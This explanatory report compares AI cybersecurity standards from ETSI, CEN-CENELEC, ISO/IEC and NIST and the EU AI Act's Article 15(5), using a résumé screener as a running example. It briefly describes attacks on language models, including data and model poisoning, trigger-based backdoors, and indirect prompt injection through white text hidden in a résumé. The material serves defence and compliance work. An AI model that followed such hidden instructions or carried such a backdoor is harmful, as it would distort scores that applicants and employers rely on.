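# Cybersecurity measures that standards require for machine-learning systems

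## What are security standards for AI systems, and what do they protect?

Security standards for AI systems are published requirements and advice for keeping attackers from stealing, corrupting or misusing these systems and the data behind them. Committees drawn from industry, academia, government and civil society write them within a standards body. Ordinary software and computer networks have had such standards for decades, but nearly all of those for AI date from 2024 or later. The argument for writing separate standards for AI is that a program that gets its behaviour from data can go wrong through that data. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, opens with risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, including poisoned training data and instructions hidden in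 material that a system reads.

### Learned models and their life cycle

Suppose an employer wants software to sort job applications. A programmer could write a rule into it, for instance that a driver's application without a licence number goes to the bottom of the pile, and anyone who later doubts the rule can find the line and change it. A *learned model* has no such lines for its decisions. Its behaviour comes from numbers, called *weights*, that a training procedure has fitted to examples. In symbols, the model computes

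y = f(x, w)

where x is the input (an application), w the weights and y the output (a score). Training looks for the w that makes the total error over the examples as small as possible:

minimise over w: Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

Here each xᵢ is a past application, yᵢ is the score it should have received, and L measures how far the model's answer is from that score. Nobody writes w by hand, and in a large language model, a learned model that takes in text and produces text, w can contain many billions of numbers. The examples therefore determine how the program behaves, as written rules do in other software. Someone who alters enough of the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) changes the program without touching its code, and someone who copies the file that holds w has most of what the developer paid for. Low total error on the examples is only weak evidence of how the model will handle an x deliberately built to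 be unlike them.

An *AI system* is the model together with the software, data, interfaces and settings around it. The distinction between model and system matters for security because an attacker who cannot access the model's weights may still have access to other parts of the system, such as an upload form.

The example from here on is a résumé screener that a software firm sells to employers. The firm took a pre-trained language model from an outside supplier and *fine-tuned* it, meaning it trained the model further on a smaller set of data, in this case past applications and recruiters' decisions about them. Members of the public upload files, and the screener gives a recruiter a score and a short summary of each. Twice a year, the firm fine-tunes the model again on records of whom the employers hired and how those people performed. This case adapts a recruitment example from the US National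 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that publishes technical guidance. The language model is an added assumption. It makes the system harder to secure, because a model that takes its instructions as plain text cannot reliably distinguish them from an applicant's text.

The screener's *life cycle* begins with data collection, when the supplier gathers text from the web and the firm gathers old applications. The supplier then trains the model, and the firm fine-tunes it and releases a tested version to employers. During use, applicants submit files every day. Each update changes the weights or the settings around them. At disposal, somebody has to delete the model, the applications and all copies of both. ETSI sorts its requirements into five phases (design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life) and maps them onto the stages in ISO/IEC 22989, an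 international standard of AI vocabulary. Such a sequence doesn't show that use of the screener feeds back into training. Updates draw on hiring outcomes, so today's input becomes next year's training data, and an applicant with no access to the firm's computers can slightly influence the weights of the next version.

Responsibility divides along the same chain. Under ETSI's definitions, the firm is a *developer*, because adapting a model counts as much as creating one, and the employer is a "System Operator", more commonly called a *deployer*. Whoever controls permissions for the application files and is responsible for their integrity is a data custodian. One organisation can hold several of these roles. ETSI notes that a deployer that changes the system can become a *provider* under the EU's AI Act, which gives providers heavier duties than deployers.

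### The assets

Security engineers call anything worth protecting an asset, and they ask whether each asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability are preserved. CEN and CENELEC's draft European standard *Artificial intelligence* (2026), usually cited as prEN 18282, takes these three terms from an older international standard, ISO/IEC 27000. Confidentiality means that no unauthorised person gets the information, integrity means that the information is accurate and complete, and availability means that an authorised user can access it on demand.

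ETSI requires developers, deployers and data custodians to keep an inventory of their assets, including how these depend on one another, and mentions the assets themselves across a dozen or so provisions. CEN and CENELEC, the two general standards bodies for Europe, devote a normative annex (one that belongs to the requirements, as opposed to the background) to assets specific to AI. For the screener the inventory would look roughly like this:

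| Asset | In the résumé screener | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning data | Past applications with recruiters' decisions; hiring outcomes | Read applicants' personal details, or change whom the next version favours |
| Test data | Applications held back to measure accuracy | Hide a fault by making the test easier |
| Weights | The supplier's model file and the firm's fine-tuned one | Copy the product, or swap in an altered version |
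| System prompt and configuration | Standing instructions for scoring, thresholds, choice of model version | Learn how to game the score, or quietly change it |
| Inputs and reference material | Uploaded files; job descriptions that the system looks up | Smuggle in instructions or misleading text |
| Interfaces and permissions | Upload page, programming interface, access to the employer's personnel database | Flood the service, or reach other systems through it |
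| Pipelines | Scripts, libraries and machines that train, package and run the model | Interfere with every later version at once |
| Outputs, logs and provenance records | Scores, summaries, records of where data and models came from | Read private material, or erase the traces of an attack |

Model weights are hard to classify because they are both program and data. A trained model can retain details of its training examples, so a firm that secures its applicants' files but publishes the weights of a model trained on them may reveal some of what the files contain.

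The standards also differ in how much of a system they cover. The draft standard prEN 18282, from CEN and CENELEC, covers only what is specific to AI and leaves servers, networks and ordinary software to conventional security standards, which continue to apply. ETSI also covers some conventional security, including access control and recovery plans. An organisation that followed only prEN 18282 would protect its model but would have no requirements for securing the machine it runs on.

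### The attacks

Seven terms cover most of what the standards are meant to resist.

- *Data poisoning* is tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. Someone with access to the hiring records marks a recruitment agency's failed candidates as successes, and the next update ranks that agency's people higher.
- *Model poisoning* is tampering with a pre-trained model or component that others build on. An attacker puts an altered copy of a popular language model on a public download site, and the firm fine-tunes it without noticing.
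- A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and either kind of poisoning can plant one. Every résumé that contains a certain odd phrase gets the top score; all others get the score they deserve.
- *Evasion* is crafting an input so that the model gives a wrong output. An unqualified applicant tries small rewordings until the score crosses the threshold for an interview.
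- *Prompt injection* is placing instructions in a model's input to divert it from its task. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions to the system, and indirect when they sit in a document that the system reads later, such as a résumé with a line of white text on white paper asking for a glowing summary.
- A *confidentiality attack* recovers training data, weights or hidden settings, often by nothing more than studying outputs. With enough queries an outsider may establish that a particular person's application was among the training data (membership inference), reconstruct sensitive details of that data (model inversion) or train a working imitation of the model (model extraction).
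- *Model flaws* are weaknesses in the model itself that an attacker can exploit. Perhaps the training data held no résumé longer than ten pages, and the screener gives anything longer a high score.

These classes overlap, and the standards define them differently. The résumé with white text is an indirect prompt injection. It also counts as evasion, because it is an input crafted to produce a wrong output, and it becomes poisoned data if the firm keeps the file and later fine-tunes on it. ETSI defines data poisoning as the introduction of malicious data into training datasets. CEN and CENELEC's draft extends the term to data that the system uses while running, including material it retrieves. A doctored job description in the employer's document store is therefore data poisoning under their draft but not under ETSI's standard. Comparing two claims of "resistance to data poisoning" requires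 knowing which definition each one uses.

A model can also produce wrong outputs without being attacked. One cause is *drift*, a change over time in a model's inputs or performance. For example, if an employer that used to hire drivers starts hiring nurses, the old training examples no longer fit. To a recruiter, the resulting errors may look like those an attack would cause. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) states more generally that unintended changes in a model's outputs can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes, and that either kind can act on the model, its inputs or its training data.

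### The documents

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ETSI does not let its drafters use "must" except in quotations. A "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only organisations that claim to follow the standard or have promised to in a contract, while a "shall" in a regulation binds everyone the regulation covers, though neither is evidence that the required measure works.

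ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, has thirteen principles, from staff training to the disposal of data and models, with numbered provisions under each. It began as a technical specification in April 2025. When it became a European Standard, national standards bodies had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. This obligation applies to those bodies, not to companies. The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), is less prescriptive. It aims to inform organisations of any size about threats specific to AI, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them.

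NIST builds on its existing catalogues. SP 800-53 lists numbered security measures, called *controls*, and a *control overlay* is a selection of them adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to write overlays for five cases: using a generative model as an assistant, using and fine-tuning a predictive model, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The screener has features of the first two, since it uses a generative model to make a prediction. The *Cyber SI Profile* applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and is wider than the other documents because it also covers criminals' use of AI in attacks and the use of AI in defence. SP 800-218A adds practices for generative models to NIST's framework for secure software development, and NIST intends to draw on it for the overlays.

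| Document | Author and date | Latest recorded status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, December 2025 | Published; national adoption due by 30 September 2026 | Voluntary; gives no presumption of meeting the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 27090:2026 | ISO/IEC, 14 October 2026 | Published | Voluntary guidance |
| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC, May 2026 | Draft, still in development in October 2026 | None yet |
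| Control overlays (IR 8605 series) | NIST, concept paper August 2025 | Annotated outline of one overlay, January 2026 | Guidance; voluntary for private firms |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST, preliminary draft December 2025 | Comments closed and under review; working sessions April and May 2026 | Voluntary |
| SP 800-218A | NIST, July 2024 | Final | Guidance; voluntary for private firms |

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". On 20 October NIST accordingly renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), and the Cyber AI Profile has become the Cyber SI Profile. Documents that NIST had already issued keep their old wording, so both sets of terms are in circulation. Elsewhere in the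 field, "superintelligence" means a machine far more capable than any human, but NIST's current usage also covers a program that ranks résumés, which it classes as "Predictive SI".

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation, places extensive duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance, with solutions appropriate to the risks and circumstances. For weaknesses specific to AI, the solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning,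 model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm.

CEN and CENELEC have organized the central clause of prEN 18282 by pairing each of five verbs with each of five kinds of attack, which gives twenty-five combinations. For data poisoning, the draft lists measures to prevent it, then measures to detect it, and so on through the verbs, and it treats the other four attacks the same way. (The draft uses "control" to mean a measure that limits an attack's consequences. "Impact limit" is a less confusing term, because NIST uses "control" for measures of every sort.) Prompt injection fits this structure badly. Article 15(5) does not name it, though it can be classed as an input designed to cause a mistake, and the draft covers threats to generative models in a single clause of about a page that is not divided by verb. That is thin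 coverage for the screener, whose most obvious exposure is text hidden in a résumé.

CEN and CENELEC write that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risk, so some *residual risk* remains even when the grid is filled in and every measure is in place. They also let a provider substitute another measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. How much discretion this gives the provider depends on the earlier risk assessment.

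In the EU, a *harmonised standard* supplies the detail that a law as general as Article 15(5) lacks. The European Commission asks the standards bodies to write the standard, then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, systems developed in accordance with the standard have a legal presumption of conformity. This means authorities start from the assumption that the systems meet the requirements the standard covers. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way.

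No such standard exists yet for cybersecurity. The Commission made its request in May 2023, and *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines, in April and August 2025. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that one of these measures allows a draft to be published directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, when national members and the public comment, without the formal vote that would normally follow. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version of the standard rather than the first.

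The enquiry on prEN 18282, a CEN and CENELEC draft, opened on 7 May 2026, according to its catalogue entry. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the public in Germany could comment until 15 July. The result of the vote is less clear. A list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still showed the draft as under development in September, and the European Parliament briefing implies the same for October. The catalogue forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. If the vote was positive, the first edition may well be the May 2026 text with its known faults uncorrected.

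One harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, arrived in the autumn. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management systems. It gives none for Article 15. The supplier of the screener's underlying language model falls under separate rules for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for those.

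The law was delayed partly because the standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including those in Article 15(5). These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places recruitment in Annex III, so the earlier date applies to the screener. It also stresses that both dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are published. If prEN 18282 appears on the date forecast in the catalogue, the firm will have less than eleven months to work with it. The firm will have even less time with a presumption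 of conformity, because the standard must first be cited in the Official Journal.

A firm that sells its screener before 2 December 2027 may be exempt from the Act for a time. According to Legal 500, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is not obvious whether fine-tuning on new hiring outcomes counts as such a change, because it alters the weights used to score each applicant but the firm writes no new code.

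## Which technical measures do the standards have in common?

Much the same measures recur across the documents, so engineers at the firm that sells the résumé screener can start on them now, before its legal deadline. A dozen are worth comparing, and some need defining. Threat modelling means working out beforehand who might attack a system and how. Separate environments keep the machines on which developers train and adjust a model apart from the live service. Supply-chain checks vet models, data and software that come from outside. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out how outsiders can report a weakness.

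### Twelve measures in five documents

The documents compared here are EN 304 223, prEN 18282, ISO/IEC 27090 and two drafts from NIST. NIST (2026) issued its overlay outline for a workshop in January and included the screening of job applicants as one of two worked examples. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and adds advice on AI where it has any.

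In the table, "required" means that the document uses "shall". "Recommended" means that it uses "should", or that a guidance-only document gives explicit advice. "Named only" means that the subject appears in a heading, definition, list or abstract without any instruction. "Absent" means that the published text has no entry for the subject, and "not publicly readable" means that any text on it is in pages that the standards body sells.

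The contents list, the introduction and some of the definitions of prEN 18282 are free to read. ISO/IEC 27090 is also for sale, and DIN's *Cybersecurity* (2026) lists its final draft from 233.60 euros. The marks for ISO/IEC 27090 are based on the official abstract and on the clause headings in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a reference page by the firm IsecT.

| Measure | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 27090 | NIST overlay outline | Cyber AI Profile |
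|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Required | Named only | Named only | Recommended | Recommended |
| Asset inventory | Required | Named only | Named only | Absent | Recommended |
| Access control | Required | Not publicly readable | Not publicly readable | Recommended | Recommended |
| Separate environments | Required | Not publicly readable | Not publicly readable | Named only | Recommended |
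| Supply-chain checks | Required | Not publicly readable | Not publicly readable | Named only | Recommended |
| Data provenance | Required for public data | Not publicly readable | Not publicly readable | Named only | Recommended |
| Security testing | Required | Named only | Not publicly readable | Recommended | Recommended |
| Vulnerability disclosure | Required | Not publicly readable | Not publicly readable | Absent | Recommended |
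| Updates | Required where possible | Not publicly readable | Not publicly readable | Absent | Recommended |
| Logging and monitoring | Logging required, monitoring recommended | Named only | Not publicly readable | Recommended | Recommended |
| Incident recovery | Required | Not publicly readable | Not publicly readable | Absent | Recommended |
| Disposal | Required | Not publicly readable | Not publicly readable | Absent | Recommended |

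Only ETSI's column contains the word "required", which reflects the type of document more than how much each organisation cares about security. ISO and NIST wrote guidance. CEN and CENELEC wrote requirements, and nearly every main clause begins with the heading "General requirements", but the headings don't show what an organisation would have to do. For example, each of the five attacks has a heading "Resolve", which might well cover recovery steps but might not.

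The last column lists every measure as "Recommended" because Megas and colleagues write that all 106 outcomes should receive consideration, and the general framework is broad enough that each of the twelve measures falls under some outcome. A measure can be "Recommended" even where they have no advice specific to AI, in which case they write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

In the overlay outline, NIST writes out 11 controls as examples and lists another 48 by title, and it calls the list incomplete. "Named only" in that column means that the measure appears only as a title, such as "Provenance" or "Separate Test Environments". Five of the twelve measures are absent from the outline because NIST assumes that its readers already have them.

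### How the documents treat conventional security

NIST assumes that an organisation has rated its AI system "moderate impact", the middle of three levels in a US federal scheme that ranks systems by the harm a breach could do. It also assumes that the organisation has already put in place the matching baseline, a ready-made selection of controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue. That baseline includes general controls for inventories, patches, recovery and wiping storage media, so the overlay can leave them out.

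Five of the 11 written-out controls are also in the baseline, and NIST explains how these apply to AI. One is least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the access they need. NIST suggests giving each training pipeline and each service that runs a model its own account, restricted to particular datasets and model files. The other six controls go beyond the baseline and include threat modelling by developers and measures to stop outsiders from extracting information about the model through ordinary use.

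The assumption suits a federal agency, which has to work from these baselines anyway. But if the screener's developer is a company of thirty people with no security department, it would have to implement the baseline controls first, which is by far the larger job. NIST seems unsure of the assumption. It asks reviewers for other ways to decide which controls to take as given, and it plans to revisit the question.

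CEN and CENELEC leave conventional security to other standards, though in an advisory annex they recommend following good software engineering practice when developing AI and including AI in an organisation's existing information security management system. If the paid pages omit general access control, for example, the standard's scope will be the reason. Megas and colleagues likewise assume that an organisation has a cybersecurity programme, and ISO calls established practices essential in the abstract for its standard.

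ETSI makes no such assumption and mixes the two kinds of security. Its provisions on staff training, disclosure policies and contracts with cloud companies could come from a standard for any software. Other provisions make sense only for AI, such as an audit trail for prompts. ETSI also requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, for each model component they hand to others. A small firm therefore gets both kinds of provision in one list of a few pages.

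The drawback is that EN 304 223 gives conventional topics a sentence or two each. Under its main provision on access control, developers and deployers are to evaluate their existing arrangements and "identify appropriate measures" for securing interfaces, models, data and pipelines. SP 800-53 has a whole family of controls on the subject. A firm with no experience of access control would learn from EN 304 223 that it needs access controls, but would have to look elsewhere for how to set them up.

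### "Shall" and "should" in EN 304 223

Every entry in ETSI's column is "required", but the entries involve very different amounts of work. Of the 72 numbered provisions, 45 use only "shall", 23 use only "should", and four contain both. All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, compared with two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring.

The only monitoring requirement is that deployers log what the system and its users do. Analysing those logs for anomalies, breaches or drift is only recommended, as is tracking the model's performance over time. An employer that kept complete logs of the screener's activity but never read them would still meet the requirement.

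ETSI also requires developers to test whatever they release as part of a security assessment, and deployers to test a system before putting it into use. It only recommends using independent testers with skills relevant to AI and checking whether the outputs would let a user reconstruct private parts of the model or its training data. A firm could therefore claim to have met the requirement if its own engineers ran a few tests they had chosen themselves.

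Several other rows divide in the same way:

- Developers and deployers have to analyse threats, but only a "should" asks them to consider data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.
- They have to write, test and maintain a recovery plan. For deployers, being able to restore a known good state is a recommendation.
- Developers have to issue security updates where possible. Treating a major update as a new model, and testing it again from the start, is optional.
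- Developers have to document where public training data came from. The web address and the date of collection, which somebody would need in order to check a report of a poisoned page, are a "should".

This is probably because an assessor can quickly check whether a log, a plan or a policy exists. It takes judgement to decide whether somebody analysed the log well, and the right amount of analysis differs between a résumé screener and a film recommender. Still, a firm that meets only the "shall" provisions may have what it needs to detect an attack but nobody looking for one.

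Some of the "shall" provisions are substantive. Developers and deployers must rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the screener's firm can't rely only on its supplier's results. They must also ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. Taken literally, this may be the most demanding requirement in the standard, and no developer could guarantee it for every possible attack. ETSI sets no threshold for "withstand" in EN 304 223 and leaves guidance on evaluation to a companion document, TS 104 216.

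The division between requirements and recommendations isn't always consistent. One provision requires an audit trail covering the management of prompts over the system's life, but a later one only recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts. A cautious developer would treat the log as required.

### Where the agreement comes from

The five groups did not arrive at these twelve measures independently, so the overlap is weaker evidence that the measures matter than it would be if they had. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidelines for secure AI development, which 19 international partners endorsed. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) based a draft code of practice on these guidelines. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* shows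 that the department planned from the outset to take the code to a global standards body.

The consultation ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024. According to DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, 80% of respondents endorsed the intervention, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. DSIT then announced in *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that it would submit the code to ETSI as the basis for TS 104 223, together with an implementation guide. When the ETSI specification came out, Infosecurity Magazine wrote in *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* that it appeared at first glance "indistinguishable" from the British code.

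EN 304 223 is the next version of that specification, and the AI Standards Hub, a British standards initiative, traces it back through the code to the NCSC and CISA guidelines. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reports that the UK will soon update its code in turn to match the European standard. Agreement between the code and the standard will therefore not count as agreement between two independent authorities.

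Much of the remaining overlap comes through OWASP, an open community that works on software security. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide to securing AI systems, claims to have shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the AI Act. The guide's founder, Rob van der Veer, told OWASP's board in *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025) that the project had successfully contributed its framework to both. According to an OWASP conference biography, he is also a co-editor in the CEN and CENELEC working group that prepared prEN 18282.

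OWASP has an interest in emphasizing its influence, so these statements need outside support, and the standards provide some. CEN and CENELEC attribute their definition of data poisoning, with small changes, to a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. ETSI lists the AI Exchange as a reference under ten of its thirteen principles, and Megas and colleagues cite it repeatedly. The person who wrote DSIT's implementation guide also co-leads another OWASP project, a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

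The NIST overlay comes closest to being derived independently. NIST took its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, matched the attacks to controls in SP 800-53, identified which controls it could assume organisations already had, and tailored its selection to the two examples. But ETSI cites an earlier edition of the same taxonomy in its principle on threats and risks, so an attack missing from the taxonomy could easily be missing from both results.

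Borrowing can also spread omissions. ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. CEN and CENELEC borrow the AI Act's definition of cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties". A recruiter who secretly alters her employer's hiring records fits that description poorly, although she could damage the screener as much as an outsider could.

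### Evidence of effect

Even an independently derived list would reflect only what experts believe. Finding out whether a measure reduces incidents would require comparing organisations that adopted it with similar organisations that did not. None of ETSI's 25 references is a study of incident rates; they are mostly laws, standards, guides and frameworks from other bodies. The support that DSIT measured in its consultation is also opinion, from people who chose to respond.

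Megas and colleagues rank each outcome as a high, moderate or foundational priority, and call the ranking "a subjective exercise" that draws on observations in the field and expert judgement. CEN and CENELEC add that a measure's effect depends on how an organisation carries it out, on the model's data and architecture, and on the system's scale and surroundings. How well a measure works in one bank's fraud detector might therefore be a poor guide to how well it works in a résumé screener.

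The standards' effect on security would be hard to measure. A firm that begins to analyse its logs will find attacks that it used to miss, so its recorded incidents may rise while its security improves. Firms that adopt a voluntary standard early are probably already more careful than others, which would make the standard look more effective than it is. Some attacks may never be recorded. ETSI, for example, expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all".

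### The case for a shared baseline

Some of the measures don't need a trial to justify them, because the reason for them lies in how they work. A firm that kept no record of where its data came from could not tell whether a web page later reported as poisoned was in its training set. If the supplier published no hash, the firm would have a hard time noticing that someone had swapped the model file in transit. This reasoning shows that a record or a hash is necessary for a particular task, but not how often the task comes up or whether a firm will carry it out.

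A common list also helps organisations in a supply chain deal with one another. ETSI requires developers to tell deployers about any AI threat they cannot resolve, so that deployers can include it in their own threat modelling. For the screener, that could be a warning that hidden text in a résumé may still influence the summary. The warning is useful only if the employer understands the term and knows that it is now partly responsible for acting on the warning. DSIT similarly said it stepped in because companies in the supply chain needed clarity about which baseline requirements to implement.

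Customers with little expertise gain the most from a shared list of measures. An employer with fifty staff can't design a security assessment for a language model, but it can ask the screener's developer which of ETSI's provisions it meets and request the evidence. If every supplier used its own list, the employer would have to judge the lists before it could compare the products.

Standards writers have begun to coordinate. The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, reports that it has joined OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and others in a forum called MOSAIC, where van der Veer described the task as "not to build another framework". Less duplication would spare firms the work of mapping one document onto another. It would also make the documents even more alike, leaving fewer outsiders to notice what all of them have missed. Standards writers may be able to limit this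 risk by agreeing on terms and minimum requirements but leaving other people to test the measures.

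## How does a risk assessment decide which measures apply?

Standards rarely specify how much of a measure a firm needs. They can require the firm that sells the résumé screener to test it and to protect its hiring records, but how much testing and protection is needed depends on what could go wrong, how badly and how often. The firm has to estimate this in a risk assessment.

### Harm to people and loss to the organisation

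The AI Act defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. CEN and CENELEC copy this definition into their draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. They also define "cybersecurity risk for AI systems" as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, again combining size with probability. This wording comes from another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, and a note associates the risk with "harm to an organization".

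The same attacks can rank differently under the two definitions. If a competitor sends the screener thousands of résumés and uses the scores to train a copy, the firm loses sales but applicants aren't harmed. If a recruitment agency gets its failed candidates marked as successes in the hiring records, better applicants miss out on interviews after the screener's next update, but the firm may lose nothing until someone notices.

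For high-risk systems, the firm's risk assessment has to include harm to applicants. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a companion draft numbered prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is explicitly not meant for "managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property or data counts only when it can affect people in one of those three ways. In a non-binding guide to the Act's cybersecurity requirements, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), similarly advises providers to build their threat models around violations of people's rights, damage to health, and serious damage to property or the environment.

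Security agencies tend to start with risks to the organisation. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) with agencies from 18 other countries as co-signatories. One question in the document's checklist is whether an AI malfunction could "endanger my organisation". This question is sensible, but a company that asked only that could overlook the applicants.

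### The sequence in prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC start the risk assessment with circumstances. The firm sets out what its résumé screener is for, which assets it has and how employers will run it. CEN and CENELEC distinguish circumstances, the short-term conditions that shape a risk, from the environment, the long-term physical, digital and organisational factors. For example, a closing date that brings in 5,000 résumés in one evening is a circumstance, and the employer's network is part of the environment.

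The firm next looks for vulnerabilities specific to AI, and then for threats that could exploit them. One vulnerability is that each update trains the screener on hiring outcomes that employers supply. The matching threat is someone with the motive and means to falsify those outcomes. The firm uses such pairs to determine which risks are relevant and which it can accept.

The firm chooses measures last, using the five verbs in Article 15(5). Against falsified outcomes, it might restrict who can edit the records (prevent), watch for sudden jumps in agencies' success rates (detect), hold back the next update (respond), remove the false records and retrain (resolve), and cap how much any one employer's data can change the scores (limit the impact). The Act requires such measures "where appropriate", so the firm may not need all five.

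Each step builds on the one before, so an early omission carries through to the end. If nobody at the firm realises that hiring outcomes feed the next update, the assessment will omit the threat of poisoning, the resulting risk and any measure against it, yet the paperwork will look complete. Lists of known attacks help firms avoid such omissions, and CEN and CENELEC give examples of threats and vulnerabilities in an annex. AESIA warns that its own list is not exhaustive, because new attacks keep appearing.

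The results of the cybersecurity draft's risk assessment go into the provider's wider risk management, which prEN 18228 covers. The draft does not set up a separate risk management system.

### NIST's method and ETSI's allowance for cost

NIST assumes its "moderate" baseline, matches known attacks to controls and adapts those controls to a particular use, such as recruitment. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that adapting a control can mean modifying it, adding guidance or filling in a value that the catalogue leaves open.

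In the January 2026 outline, NIST labels each written-out control with codes for the attacks it addresses. "Prevent Exfiltration", for example, has five codes for attacks that extract information about a model or its training data. NIST advises that how often to test for such leaks may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. NIST has adapted the controls only lightly so far, adding explanation to all 11, filling in a value for one (how often to scan for vulnerabilities) and changing the wording of none.

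Likelihood plays almost no part in this selection. The "moderate" rating reflects how much harm a breach could do, and the taxonomy lists what attackers can do, regardless of how often they do it. NIST can therefore recommend automated monitoring for poisoning attempts without estimating how common they are. But it leaves organisations to apply the controls "on an as-needed basis", and whoever decides what a firm needs will probably consider likelihood.

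ETSI requires a security assessment before an organisation decides to create an AI system, and further threat modelling and risk management whenever a new setting or configuration option raises security risks. Developers must also manage the risks of functions that the system doesn't need. For example, if the screener's language model can read images but the firm only uses text, an applicant might be able to hide instructions in a photograph. The simplest remedy is to turn off image input.

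Deployers must apply controls to the risks they find, but ETSI also lets them consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing those controls. Some allowance of this kind is unavoidable, because an employer with fifty staff can't spend what a bank spends. But the employer sets the tolerance even though applicants bear much of the harm. Article 15(5) of the Act, which AESIA reproduces in full, requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and doesn't mention cost or risk tolerance. A provider could argue that cost is one of the circumstances, but it would be unwise to assume that a decision acceptable under ETSI's standard is also acceptable under the Act.

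### A risk register for the screener

A risk register is a table of risks with a score and a decision for each. In the example below, severity and likelihood each run from 1 to 5, and

score = severity × likelihood.

The firm adds measures for any risk that scores 8 or more and accepts the rest. The numbers in this example are invented. Multiplication is only a common convention, since the legal definition uses the word "combination" without specifying how to combine.

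| Risk | Severity for applicants | Likelihood | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a résumé distort its summary | 3 | 4 | 12 | Treat |
| Falsified hiring outcomes bias the next update | 4 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 16 | Depends on the likelihood |
| A flood of uploads stops the screener on a closing date | 2 | 3 | 6 | Accept |
| A competitor trains an imitation on the scores | 1 | 2 | 2 | Accept |

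The last row shows why the definition of risk matters. An imitation of the screener has a severity of 1 for applicants but might have a severity of 4 for the firm, which would raise the score to 8 and change the decision.

In the second row, the likelihood is harder to estimate than the severity. A severity of 4 is fairly easy to defend, because a poisoned update could cost many qualified people an interview at every employer that uses the screener. One engineer rates the likelihood as 1, since only the employers' own staff can edit the records. She can cite ANSSI, which judges that poisoning a training database "requires significant effort from the attacker" because developers' practices tend to make models more resilient. Her colleague rates it as 4, because agencies earn fees from placements and the firm has no control over who can edit records at dozens of employers. Neither ANSSI nor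 the colleague gives figures to support these judgements. The first estimate gives a score of 4 and the second a score of 16, so whether the firm does nothing or starts an expensive programme of checks depends on a number that nobody has measured.

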